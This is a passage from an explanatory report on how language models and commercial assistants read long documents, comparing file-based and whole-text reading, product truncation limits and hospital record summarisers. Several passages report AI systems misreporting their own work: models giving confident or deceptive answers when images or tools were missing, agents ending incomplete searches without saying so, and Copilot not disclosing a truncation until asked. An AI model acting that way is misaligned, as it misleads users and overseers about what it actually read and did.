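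Every command and result stays in the window, which gradually fills up, so the software frees space through compaction. When the history reaches a threshold (12,000 tokens in the strictest setting for most tests), the software tells the model to stop and write a recap of its findings, their locations and the remaining steps. It then starts a new conversation with only the instructions, the question and the recap. Belcak and colleagues found that the best recaps picked out what the next steps needed rather than summarising all the work evenly. Anything left out of the recap is gone from the window, but the model can open the file again.

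### Seven tests against the full text

The researchers used seven benchmarks to compare this method with loading the text. The scores below are percentages from the smallest window they tried, which was 48,000 tokens for NIAH and 16,000 for the others.

| Benchmark | Material | Opus 4.5, text loaded | Opus 4.5, from file | GPT 5.6 Sol, text loaded | GPT 5.6 Sol, from file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
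| LongBench v2 | Varied long documents | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG | Sets of financial, legal or academic papers | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | Sets of reports and other real documents | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Counting-Stars | Numbers scattered through a text | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| NIAH | One sentence hidden in essays | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER | Mostly hidden items | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
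| BABILong | Simple facts hidden in books | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

Across all settings, the change ranged from −0.4 to +40.0 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from +1.0 to +30.9 for GPT 5.6 Sol. Every gain of 20 points or more came from the last three tests, which hide facts in unrelated text. Keyword search is well suited to finding such facts, and Belcak and colleagues attribute the perfect NIAH scores to wording shared by the question and the hidden sentence.

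The models in the "text loaded" columns also probably didn't receive all of the text. Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, but the RULER texts are 256,000 or 500,000 tokens long, and Belcak and colleagues don't explain what happened to the excess. GPT 5.6 Sol has a window of over a million tokens, but on BABILong it took in only about 126,000 per question. The texts there range from 64,000 to 1 million tokens, and would average about 390,000 if each of the five lengths is double the last and has the same number of questions. Missing text would also explain why GPT 5.6 Sol failed a fifth of the time to find one sentence hidden in the text, even though the leading models of 2025 could already do this almost perfectly. The largest gains may therefore come more from truncation in the comparison runs than from selective reading.

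LongBench v2 may have the opposite problem, with both runs reading selectively. GPT 5.6 Sol took in about 18,000 new tokens per question in the comparison run and 19,000 when it read from the file. The documents range from 8,000 to about 2 million words, so loading them whole should have taken far more tokens. If both runs did read selectively, that would help explain why their scores are close.

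LOONG and AA-LCR are better evidence, because they use real documents and the token counts are consistent with loading them in full. Reading from files raised GPT 5.6 Sol's score by 3.4 points on LOONG and 1 point on AA-LCR, and Opus 4.5's by 9.2 and 19 points. Some of the improvement may come from the models having more chance to think when they read from files. On LOONG, GPT 5.6 Sol wrote fewer than 100 tokens per question with the text loaded, and about 8,600 when it worked from the files. Still, these two tests support the claim that selective reading need not reduce accuracy on questions about sets of real documents.

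Belcak and colleagues estimate that costs fell by a factor of 6.5 to 54.6 for Opus 4.5 and 4.4 to 233.3 for GPT 5.6 Sol. These estimates assume that providers would charge less for short contexts. At September 2026 list prices, the cost of running GPT 5.6 Sol fell from $1,090 to $423 on LOONG and from $56 to $0.80 on NIAH, but rose from $79 to $90 on LongBench v2.

### Questions about whole novels

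*SagaScale* is closer to what people do with a book. It has 1,124 questions about 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens. A model wrote the questions from passages in the novel and plot summaries on Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. The researchers told it to write questions that require several passages but have a short answer, such as a name or a number. They then removed every question that any of four leading models could answer from memory. When they checked 100 of the remaining questions by hand, 95 were fully correct.

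The researchers compared three ways of giving a model the novel. In simple retrieval, software supplied the three best-matching passages of 512 tokens each. In repeated retrieval, the model could run up to eight searches and reword its query after each one. In the third, the model received the whole book in its context window. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Simple retrieval | Repeated retrieval | Whole book |
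|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 1,000,000 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,000,000 | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 200,000 | 49.5 | 64.8 | 74.3 |
| o1 | 200,000 | 55.6 | 64.4 | 51.7 |
| Average of 14 models and settings | – | 51.5 | 58.0 | 62.4 |

The rows for Claude Opus 4 and o1 cover only the shorter books that fit their context windows, so they can't be compared with the rows above them. Loading the whole book gave the best result for 7 of the 14 models and settings. In six of the other seven, between 12 and 31 percent of the whole-book replies did not put the answer in the required format, so the scores may understate how well those models read the books.

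Most of the models with million-token windows did worse as books got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed about the same up to a million tokens. With repeated retrieval, average accuracy was still 5.5 points lower on books of up to a million tokens than on books of up to 128,000. When models were given the whole book, the drop was 6.3 points.

Repeated retrieval also depends on knowing when to stop. The researchers describe this with a simple model, in which each step has a chance *a* of ending in a correct answer and a chance *e* of ending in a wrong one. Otherwise the model searches again:

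share answered correctly = a / (a + e)

If both chances are 20 percent, the model ends up right half the time. If greater care lowers *e* to 10 percent, it ends up right two thirds of the time, although it is no better at finding the answer. The formula assumes unlimited searches that don't affect each other. The results fit the general idea, since models that gave fewer wrong answers in simple retrieval, where they could also decline to answer, tended to do better with repeated searches.

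### Why the two studies point different ways

The reading tools differed greatly. In *SagaScale*, eight searches could return at most 12,288 tokens, about 5 percent of an average English novel, and the model could not read on from a passage it had found. Belcak and colleagues let the model search for exact words and open the text around each match. In the bridge report, for example, an exact search for "paragraph 41" would find the correction to the inspection date, which a search by meaning would probably miss.

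*Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) supports this explanation. In its tests on long conversation histories, keyword search beat search by meaning with every combination of model and surrounding software when the results went straight into the conversation. When the software put the results in a file instead, search by meaning sometimes did better, so small details of the software can evidently matter as much as the search method.

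The tasks differed too. Unlike a fact hidden in unrelated essays, the answer to a question about a novel may depend on scenes hundreds of pages apart, and the novel may call a character by several names. *SagaScale* also used older models, from 2024 and 2025, and GPT 5.6 Sol is probably better at planning a search than any of them.

Finally, the full-text conditions were not equally fair. *SagaScale* counted a book that didn't fit as a failure but also reported separate scores for the books that did fit, whereas the November paper gives only combined scores. A direct test, which nobody appears to have published, would give *SagaScale*'s novels to a current model twice, once in its window and once as a file with good search tools. Until such a test is published, loading the whole book is the safer choice for a novel that fits the window of a model known to handle that length, and selective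 reading is a good choice for finding facts in documents that don't fit.

### Reading everything in pieces

A model that works from a file doesn't have to read selectively. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a way for it to go through all of a text that is too long for its window:

1. The software stores the text as a variable, a named item that a program can use, and tells the model little more than how long it is.
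2. The model writes a program that cuts the text into pieces.
3. The program sends each piece to a second model with a question about it, and stores the replies in further variables.
4. The model looks at short extracts of the results, writes more code if necessary, and finally gives an answer.

For the bridge report, the program might cut the text into 60 pieces of 10,000 tokens and use a model to check whether each piece corrects a date given elsewhere. The main model would then see a short list of corrections instead of 600,000 tokens. This resembles hierarchical merging, except that the model designs the steps to suit the question.

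The researchers chose tasks that require reading different amounts of the text. CodeQA asks about a few files in a large body of computer code, and BrowseComp-Plus asks about a handful of documents among 1,000. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare nearly every pair of entries. The table gives the scores for GPT-5, which has a context window of 272,000 tokens. OpenCode is a programming assistant that could read the text from a file.

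| Method | CodeQA (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text loaded | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method, no second model | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive method | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

On the first two tasks, many or all of the texts were too long to load, and methods that could search them did far better. The second model helped little on those tasks. It helped more when the answer depended on the whole text, because without it the main model relied on keywords. Compaction barely helped on OOLONG and didn't help at all on OOLONG-Pairs, because it relies on being able to discard some early details and these tasks require almost all of them.

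The OOLONG figures rest on only 50 questions, so each one is worth two points. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5 in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* and got 53.0 with the second model and 50.5 without it. The large gap in the original may have been partly due to chance. On tests over a wider range of lengths, they found that the recursive method often did worse than loading the whole text when it fitted. The method was also less effective on tasks that call for broad understanding, where simple rules for searching and cutting the text help less. Analysing a novel is probably such a task.

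Alizadeh and colleagues got better results by having the model try eight times. They kept the attempts that gave the most common answer, then chose one by its stated confidence and length. This raised GPT-5's OOLONG score from 53.0 to 65.5. Agreement between attempts may be a useful sign that a short answer is correct, but two good summaries of the same book will rarely have the same wording.

### Tasks that require the whole text

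When a model chooses what to read, the amount it reads barely grows with the length of the document. Belcak and colleagues found that most of Opus 4.5's conversations on LongBench v2 and LOONG stayed within a similar range of lengths, however long the documents were. On LOONG, GPT 5.6 Sol took in about 19,000 new tokens per question, compared with 170,000 when the text was loaded. Reading 19,000 tokens of the bridge report would cover about 29 of its 900 pages, or 3 percent.

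Reading 29 well-chosen pages can be enough for the resident who wants to know which official withdrew the repair money. The model can search for "withdrew", open page 500 and quote the name. But the correct answer gives her no reason to think the model has read page 850, and 29 pages are not enough if she then asks for a summary of the report or for every warning that officials ignored.

Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, tested requests of the second kind on the models of late 2026. They used ten collections of between 4,676 and 290,956 documents, including contract clauses, court decisions and medical papers. Each request asked for every document that met some condition, which about one in twenty did. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra worked in Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. For comparison, a simple program had the cheaper GPT-6 Luna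 read every document. These results are for random halves of the collections.

| Reader | Matching documents found | Returned documents that matched | Tokens processed, relative to the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56 times |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61 times |

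All three leading models had F1 scores of about 93 or 94 on a sample of only 100 documents, half of them matching, so judging the documents was not the main difficulty. In the large collections, the two OpenAI models mostly wrote rules, such as a list of words that suggest a contradiction, and had a program apply them. On one collection, GPT-6.1 Sol read no text from 98.9 percent of the documents. Its rules still found many matching documents but missed those with unexpected wording. When the collections were increased from a tenth of their full size to full size, the share of matching documents it found fell from 80 to 48 percent.

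Opus 5.5 usually divided the collection among dozens of copies of a smaller model, and its share fell only from 84 to 81 percent. But it found hardly more than the simple program did and cost about eleven times as much.

Most of these collections are far larger than a book. The two smallest have 600,000 to 700,000 tokens, about as many as the bridge report, and all three models found a very high share of the matching documents in them. The worrying result for single documents is that in 184 of 200 runs, the OpenAI models' final message never acknowledged that the search was incomplete. Opus 5.5, which read much more, said in 72 of 100 runs that its results might be incomplete.

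A summary of a whole book also depends on the whole text, but there seem to be no tests from 2026 of how well selective reading works for summaries. The seven benchmarks in the November paper all have questions with definite answers, as do *SagaScale* and the recursive experiments. When Hicke and colleagues compared summaries of 150 novels, they loaded the full text. Their chapter map could be reused on summaries that a model writes from a file. The software's record of which passages the model opened would then show whether it had read the chapters that its summary leaves out.

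## Assistants that read only part of a file

Researchers can check a log to see which passages a model opened, but people who use commercial assistants usually see only the answer. One user of Kagi Assistant, a paid service that offers models from several companies, also saw a word count. The user uploaded a text file of about 80,000 words and noticed that the count after processing was about 2,300, less than 3 percent of the file. The whole file would have fitted, because the model could take in 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words. The user wrote that if Kagi was cutting files to save money, it should label the cuts clearly.

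Kagi's help page doesn't explain the 2,300-word figure. Kagi cuts off message text after 100,000 characters and refuses uploads above 30 MB, but it doesn't publish how much of an accepted file reaches the model. At six characters a word, 100,000 characters is nearly 17,000 words, about seven times what this user saw. Kagi also shortens conversations once they reach about 32,000 tokens, still far more than 2,300 words. The software may have cut the file off, summarised it or picked out excerpts, and the user couldn't tell which.

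Another Kagi user found that the assistant loaded only the first 2,000 lines of a longer document, whichever model was selected. A different user uploaded a manual for an old programming language, and the first summary was about the advertisements on its last page.

In a separate request, a user asked Kagi to show how much text the assistant had read, which would let users work out the percentage themselves. The user also wanted to see the file type, any other pages the assistant had consulted and, ideally, the full text the model received. They gave the example of a journal article for which their browser showed only the abstract and references. The assistant produced ten bullet points about it, including a claim the user couldn't find in the abstract or references. The assistant might have read the full article, followed a reference or made the claim up.

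### What the products do with long files

The larger companies publish more of their limits. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* covers the general rules, and its *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains how the version for large organisations handles text. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* covers Claude's limits, and its *Troubleshoot Claude error messages* covers the error messages. Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* covers Gemini, and its *Frequently asked questions* covers NotebookLM, a tool for questioning a collection of documents. Woodward (2026) announced Google's renaming of the tool in July in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*. For Microsoft Copilot, the table combines an entry in Microsoft's product roadmap, *RM478646* (2025), with a complaint by Dennis (2026) in *Copilot in Word*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum.

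| Product | What it refuses | What it does with a long file it accepts | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, general rules | Text over 2 million tokens, documents over 512 MB | No published figure for how much the model reads | None described for partial reading |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | As above | Loads the first 110,000 tokens and searches the rest | None described |
| Claude, chats | PDFs over 1,000 pages, messages too long for the chat | Reads the text, but ignores pictures and charts in PDFs over 100 pages | An error if it refuses the file or message |
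| Claude, projects | Files over 30 MB | Searches for relevant content | None described |
| Gemini app | Documents over 100 MB | May miss details or leave content out | "Your uploads may be too large for the best results" |
| NotebookLM (now Gemini Notebook) | Sources over 500,000 words or 200 MB | Searches for relevant content when there are many sources | The import fails if a source is too large; none described for partial reading |
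| Copilot in Word | No refusal described | Summarises up to about 1.5 million words, according to Microsoft; read only part of a 65,000-word document, according to a user | None until the user asked |

The 900-page bridge report is within all the file limits in the table, but the products would treat it very differently. ChatGPT Enterprise would load pages 1 to 165, or 18 percent of the report. Those pages cover the corroded cables on page 100, but the model would have to search to find the withdrawn money on page 500 and the corrected date on page 850. According to OpenAI, its GPT models run one search per question and its o-series models usually run two or three. The o-series is an older line, so these details may be out of date.

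Adding a second document further reduces the share of the first that is loaded. OpenAI splits 55,000 tokens equally between the documents and divides another 55,000 in proportion to what is left of each. If the resident also uploaded a 200,000-token audit, the loaded share of the bridge report would fall from 18 to 12 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that this method can work poorly for summaries of very large documents and suggests breaking them up and asking for a summary of the summaries, which is a manual form of hierarchical merging.

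OpenAI also offers sample instructions for the model to quote the exact text behind each answer, which makes answers easier to check, and to reply "No information found" if it can't find any supporting text. But the model can reach 82 percent of the bridge report only through search, so that reply could mean that the search missed the right page.

Claude would accept the report as a PDF but ignore its charts and photographs. If the report were a scan with no machine-readable text, Claude might have nothing to read. A million-token window could hold all the text, but with a smaller one the resident might get an error advising her to attach fewer or smaller files. Projects keep files for use in several chats. In them, Anthropic uses retrieval to load only what seems relevant, although its upload guide still requires a project's files to fit in the window together.

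The free version of Gemini would fit about 5 percent of the report in its context window, if Google still uses the 32,000-token limit described in 9to5Google's *Free Gemini users can now upload, analyze documents* in February 2025. Of the warnings in the table, only Gemini's covers files that the product accepts but doesn't read in full, and it doesn't include the share read.

The report is 50,000 words under NotebookLM's limit, so the tool would accept it. Google lists three reasons why NotebookLM sometimes fails to answer a question. The source may contain language that triggers a safety filter, even in a historical context. The question may be too vague for the search to find the right passage, or the answer may not be in the sources. If a user gets no answer, the information may therefore still be in the report.

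Microsoft's published length limit for Copilot in Word rose a hundredfold between 2024 and April 2025. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Keep it short and sweet* recommended no more than 15,000 words for tasks that need the whole document. Copilot might read only the beginning of anything longer, and Microsoft acknowledged that the product did not remind users of the limit. Visser (2024), a product manager at Microsoft, raised the recommendation for summaries to about 80,000 words that July. By April 2025 the figure was 1.5 million words.

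In March 2026, Dennis noticed that Copilot was reading only part of a 65,000-word document that it had read in full a couple of weeks earlier. Copilot didn't mention the problem until he asked, when it replied that Word had sent only part of the text, with a message that the content "has been truncated to meet size constraints". Removing the images and table of contents made no difference. A moderator answered that the 1.5-million-word figure was a general guideline, not a guarantee that Word would send the whole document.

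Dennis then opened the document in Microsoft's separate Copilot app and asked about a line near the end, which the app found. This suggests that the limit was in Word's software, not the model. The test doesn't show that the app would read the whole document to summarise it, because a search can find one line without reading the rest.

### Why the model often can't report the gap

If a user asks an assistant whether it read the whole file, the answer is often unreliable, because the software selects the text before the model processes it. If the text is cut at the end of a sentence, the model may have no sign that more pages exist. A table of contents that lists later chapters would be a clue, but the model might not compare it with the text. With retrieval, the model may be able to detect that it has only excerpts, but not how much of the document they cover.

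*CRITICAL BUG*, a post on a Google forum, describes a customised version of Gemini that answered questions from a 150-kilobyte data file. From mid-December 2025, according to the post, it ignored every entry after 1 December and told the user that the data did not exist. The user guessed that a change in Google's software was the cause.

Sometimes the model does receive a sign that text is missing. When Kagi's assistant loaded 2,000 lines of a longer document, the text ended in mid-sentence with the word "snip". The model's displayed reasoning described the document as apparently cut off, and the tool for fetching more lines as no longer available. If Copilot quoted Word's truncation message accurately, it had evidently received that message too, but it didn't mention it until Dennis asked.

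An early version of GPT-4 disclosed more about how much of a file it had read. In *Gpt-4-1106-preview does not read the whole file like web ChatGpt4 does*, a developer complained that the model used less than a tenth of a 30,000-word file, which the developer knew because some replies contained the phrase "Based on the first 6% of the file". Another developer in the thread reported that the model gave the percentage it had read so far and kept requesting confirmation to continue. It was apparently opening the file in stages, so it could report how much it had read.

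Developers may also instruct a model not to mention that text was cut. In *Truncating warnings*, Tommy_Medal describes asking Gemini for a warning whenever Antigravity, Google's programming tool, shortened their conversation. Gemini replied that it received a notice each time, along with an order not to acknowledge it. This is weak evidence that the order exists, since models can invent details about their own instructions and nobody in the thread confirmed it. Such an order could also have a harmless purpose, such as keeping the model from interrupting the work to report every cut.

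### Questions about missing images

OpenAI tested how models respond to missing images by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), its earlier reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT‑5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which documents the model's safety tests, describes the training behind this improvement. OpenAI either removed important content from users' requests, switched off tools or made tools return errors, and then rewarded the model for admitting it couldn't complete the task. In a test with broken web-browsing tools, o3 gave deceptive answers 61 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for GPT-5.

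GPT-5's training included situations with missing images, so the 9 percent may not reflect how it handles other kinds of gaps. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that have no proper answer as posed. GPT-5 recognised 53 percent of them and o3 recognised 44 percent.

OpenAI repeated its deception tests for GPT-5.4, but *MIRAGE* (2026) suggests that the problem with images persists. The paper tested leading models by asking them questions about images without providing the images. It notes that a failed upload would produce the same situation in ordinary use. With extra instructions of a kind common in AI testing, most of the models answered confidently 90 to 100 percent of the time. The instructions raised the rate considerably, so a deployer's own instructions might also affect whether a model mentions that a file is missing.

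Further training can reduce the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested one method on ten models. Before training, the models answered 45 to 88 percent of questions when the image was blank or wrong. Afterwards, they answered 3 to 18 percent. The trained models no longer answered questions about blank images, but they sometimes still answered when given a real image of the right type but the wrong subject, such as another patient's scan. They also refused to answer some questions about valid images.

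None of these tests involved long texts. A missing chart should be easier to notice than a missing page, because the question refers to a chart and the input contains none. A truncated report is more like the other patient's scan, since the model has plenty of the right kind of material and lacks only the part that matters. OpenAI's 9 percent is therefore probably too optimistic for truncated documents. The result with broken tools is more relevant to assistants that open files themselves, because a failed page read can return an error that the model could report.

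The training method should also work for assistants that read only part of a file. A developer could cut documents at random points and reward the model for saying that the text is incomplete. The developer would also need to include complete documents and penalise the model for calling them incomplete, so that it doesn't learn to doubt every document.

### Cost, speed and unwanted warnings

Deployers have a financial reason to limit how much a model reads. Kagi's $25 monthly plan covers $20 of model costs. At $8 per million input tokens, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, an 80,000-word file costs about 85 cents to send. Excluding the cost of the answers, the $20 would cover 23 questions if the whole file were sent at full price each time, or about 800 if only 2,300 words were sent. Discounts for stored text would narrow the gap, but a deployer that charges a flat fee still has a strong incentive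 to send less.

Users also object when they are not warned about costs. In *Apparently I am a huge fan of Kagi Assistant*, a customer describes using $268.15 of a $270 yearly allowance without seeing the reminder Kagi had promised.

Refusing a file avoids a misleading answer, but it can drive customers away. JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, restricts attachments in its assistant because of a fair-usage limit. In *Assistant cannot analyze large files*, the user serdar complained about the resulting error and wrote that another well-known assistant didn't have this problem. That assistant may have handled the files better or read only part of them without warning the user.

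According to Google Cloud's *Chat with the assistant*, its business assistant analyses large spreadsheets by running code instead of reading the entire file, which can make responses slower. It rejects workbooks that are too large with a generic error such as "Precondition check failed", so users can't tell from the message that size is the problem.

Warnings can also annoy users, as they did the developer whose model kept asking whether to read on. They are often unnecessary, too. Microsoft explained in 2024 that a document's length typically doesn't prevent Copilot from answering a question about a specific topic, but does affect a summary. A warning on every long file would therefore reach many people who were going to get a good answer anyway, and they might learn to ignore it. This is a reasonable objection to frequent pop-ups, but a much weaker one to a warning that appears only when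 someone asks for a summary, or to a figure beside the file name, like the word count that alerted the Kagi user.

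## Hospital record summaries that drew on a small share of the notes

Users of consumer assistants rarely learn how much of a file the model read, but researchers measured this in a health system with seven hospitals. Epic, the leading supplier of software for patient records, offers a tool called Inpatient Insights, or IP Insights, that summarises a patient's record for hospital staff. In a paper published in August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated 706 of its summaries from 445 hospital stays. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool used an average of 5.8 percent of the available notes, and an automatic detector flagged 11.79 percent of the facts in the summaries as unsupported. How alarming these figures are depends on how the researchers counted.

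### How long a patient's record is

In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes available to doctors at 730,968 visits to two emergency departments in Wisconsin. The table covers patients who were then admitted to a general ward.

| Year | Median notes | Median words | Median tokens | A quarter of records exceeded (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 182 | 29,288 | 50,986 | 128,649 |
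| 2014 | 328 | 54,153 | 93,972 | 241,014 |
| 2018 | 449 | 81,139 | 140,377 | 347,990 |
| 2022 | 541 | 95,411 | 165,193 | 413,185 |

By 2022 a typical admitted patient's notes were as long as a novel. They took about 173 tokens per 100 words, compared with 133 for ordinary English, probably because of the abbreviations, drug names and numbers. The counts leave out laboratory results, radiology reports and notes from other health systems, so the full records were longer. An emergency doctor who sees three new patients an hour has 20 minutes to read each patient's record and do everything else for that patient.

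Notes have also become more repetitive over the years. A diagnosis of diabetes may appear in hundreds of notes, so a summary is unlikely to miss it, but some very important facts appear only once or twice. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns that a fluent summary may leave out an allergy or an earlier treatment that failed.

### What 5.8 percent of the notes means

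Yesil Science doesn't say which notes counted as available, so it's unclear how many notes 5.8 percent represents. It would be about 31 if the patient's whole record of 541 notes counted, but only about six if the count was limited to the current stay and a week in hospital produced 100 notes. A high percentage can be just as misleading. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a model chose which notes to read and used 53.2 percent of those available, but this was an average of 3.73 notes out of about seven.

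Epic evidently designed the tool to summarise a patient's recent history, not the whole of it. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes it as analysing recent patient data. *Inpatient Provider APeX Spring Upgrade 2026* (Devin N, 2026), a notice to staff at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), lists three summaries that the tool writes about the current stay: the patient's background and progress in hospital, changes in the last 36 hours, and points from recent notes. Hackensack Meridian Health's *New AI Tools in Epic to Streamline Clinical Workflows* (2026) describes a separate Epic tool that summarises past visits before an outpatient appointment.

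The tool is therefore probably intended to draw on a small share of the whole record, but drawing on a small share of the current stay's notes would be harder to justify, at least for the summary meant to cover the whole stay. The seven hospitals may also have set up the tool differently from UCSF.

The share of notes also says little about the share of important facts that reached the model. Suppose the tool picked 5.8 percent of the notes at random. The chance that it would pick at least one of the *n* notes containing a particular fact is roughly:

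chance = 1 − (1 − 0.058)^n

If the tool picked notes at random, the chance that it would pick at least one mentioning a given fact is 95 percent for a fact that appears in 50 notes, but 5.8 percent for a bad reaction to a sedative that a doctor recorded once. A tool that favours recent notes would do better on yesterday's events and worse on a reaction from ten years ago. Yesil Science's charge that the tool ignores more than 94 percent of the record is too harsh for repeated facts, but it may be fair for facts that appear only once.

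### How many of the facts were wrong

The detector split each summary into single facts, much as GPT-4 did in the study of novels, and judged each one. It found 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about 60 per summary, and flagged about seven per summary. Yesil Science calls all the flagged facts fabricated, but some may have been inaccurate rather than made up.

The researchers developed the detector using 30 summaries, then compared its results with physicians' judgments on the remaining five, which contained 295 facts. The detector matched the physicians on 286 of them (96.95 percent). But if 12 percent of those facts were wrong, a detector that never flagged anything would still have matched the physicians on 88 percent.

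The nine disagreements could be false alarms, missed errors or a mixture:

true error rate = flagged rate − false alarms + missed errors

If all nine were false alarms and the same pattern held in the other 671 summaries, the true rate would be 11.79 − 3.05 = 8.7 percent. If all nine were missed errors, it would be 14.8 percent. Five summaries are also too few to represent hundreds of patients, since one confusing record could change the result considerably. The second decimal place in 11.79 is therefore meaningless, and "about one fact in ten" is a fair reading of the evidence.

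The researchers also had the tool regenerate summaries, and compared 385 pairs of old and new versions. The two versions had identical wording in 32.7 percent of pairs and the same meaning in 37.9 percent. Of the 259 pairs with different wording, only about 20 had the same meaning. A doctor who refreshes the summary may therefore lose a fact that was there before. This does not prove that one version in each pair was wrong, because two correct summaries can include different facts, and new notes may have arrived between the two versions.

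None of these figures measures omissions, which are the more obvious risk when a tool uses few notes. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 summaries from an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego. They mentioned missing information 46 times and fabricated or erroneous information 5 times. In another 27 comments they raised technical limits, mainly the tool's limit of 8,192 tokens for input and output together. One physician complained that this had restricted the summary to two notes.

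A larger context window would not have prevented all the omissions. In one case, the summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, even though the model had received the note recording this. Kahl and colleagues tested the tool in 2024 with a GPT-4 model from March 2023, so their counts are weak evidence about the current product. The counts also probably understate omissions, which are hard to spot without having read the notes.

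### ChatEHR and the whole patient timeline

Stanford Medicine built ChatEHR to give a model access to a patient's entire record. The system can handle records of up to 20 million tokens, according to *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026). The user opens a tab in the patient's record, selects the types of data and the period to include, and then asks a question or requests a summary. If the selected material is too long for the model's context window, the software splits it into chunks, has models process them in parallel and combines the replies.

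In ChatEHR's first three months, staff used it in about 23,000 sessions and it processed over 19 billion tokens, an average of more than 800,000 per session. The average query cost 16 cents, so cost need not limit a hospital to a small share of the notes. However, users loaded every type of data in only a third of sessions.

A pathologist still could not identify the cancer in a lymph node biopsy after almost 70 stains. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another institution in the patient's record, which led to a definite answer. A tool limited to notes from the current stay could easily have missed that diagnosis.

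Shah and colleagues used an automatic judge to check 719 summaries from September to December 2025. They found an average of 0.73 fabrications, which they call hallucinations, and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. Half of the summaries had at most one error of either kind. During the July pilot, the averages were 0.74 and 1.75. Common errors included putting events in the wrong order, confusing laboratory values and attributing actions to the wrong person.

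These figures can't show whether ChatEHR is more accurate than IP Insights, because they are errors per summary rather than per fact. If a ChatEHR summary contained 60 facts, 2.33 errors would be an error rate of 4 percent. If it contained 20, the rate would be 12 percent, about the same as for IP Insights.

The automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did not read the whole record. For each short piece of a summary, software searched the record for the 200 most similar excerpts, each up to 500 characters long, and gave the judge only those. The excerpts total at most 100,000 characters, while a record can run to millions. If the search missed the note supporting a true statement, the statement would look fabricated to the judge.

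An earlier Stanford pilot suggests that length is not always the main difficulty. It tested automatic summaries of a year of notes for patients visiting an ear, nose and throat clinic, and reviewers found two thirds of them usable. Drafts summarising a single nursing shift had far less material to cover, but only one in eight was usable. The nursing drafts needed better instructions and better selection of data.

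ChatEHR addresses one problem with partial reading. Its standing instructions tell the model to explain, when it can't find an answer, that the information is not in the data or may fall outside the period the user selected. A doctor who loaded two years of notes and asked about an old operation should therefore learn that it might have happened earlier. This works because the user chose the period, which isn't the case when software cuts a file without notice.

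### The Scout trial, where most of the flags were wrong

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested a system at Duke Health that searches the record selectively. Scout plans a search, collects relevant notes and data, and writes an answer with a citation for every claim. For claims that come from notes, it also shows the passage it used.

Seven senior physicians each wrote a realistic task and chose ten patients whose records they knew. Twenty staff members who did not know the patients completed ten cases each, five with Scout and five with only the ordinary record system. Scout reduced the average time per case from 9.67 to 6.03 minutes. The senior physicians then graded the results without knowing which were produced with Scout. Accuracy, completeness and relevance were no worse with Scout, within a margin of half a point on a 0-to-10 scale.

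The completeness grades are especially useful because the graders knew the records, like the readers who had already finished their novels. They could notice missing facts, which the automatic checks of IP Insights and ChatEHR were not designed to do. But the participants had been told to verify Scout's work before submitting it, so the trial measured people working with Scout and doesn't show how complete its answers are when nobody checks them.

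The researchers also used GPT-4.1 as an automatic judge of Scout's outputs for all 70 patient cases, and it flagged few errors. When they checked every claim by hand for five of the patients, the record supported most of the claims the judge had flagged.

This seems to contradict the 96.95 percent agreement in the IP Insights study, but both results are possible, because the share of false alarms depends on how common real errors are. Suppose a judge is wrong about 3 percent of true claims and 3 percent of false ones, and checks 1,000 claims:

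| Claims that are really false | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
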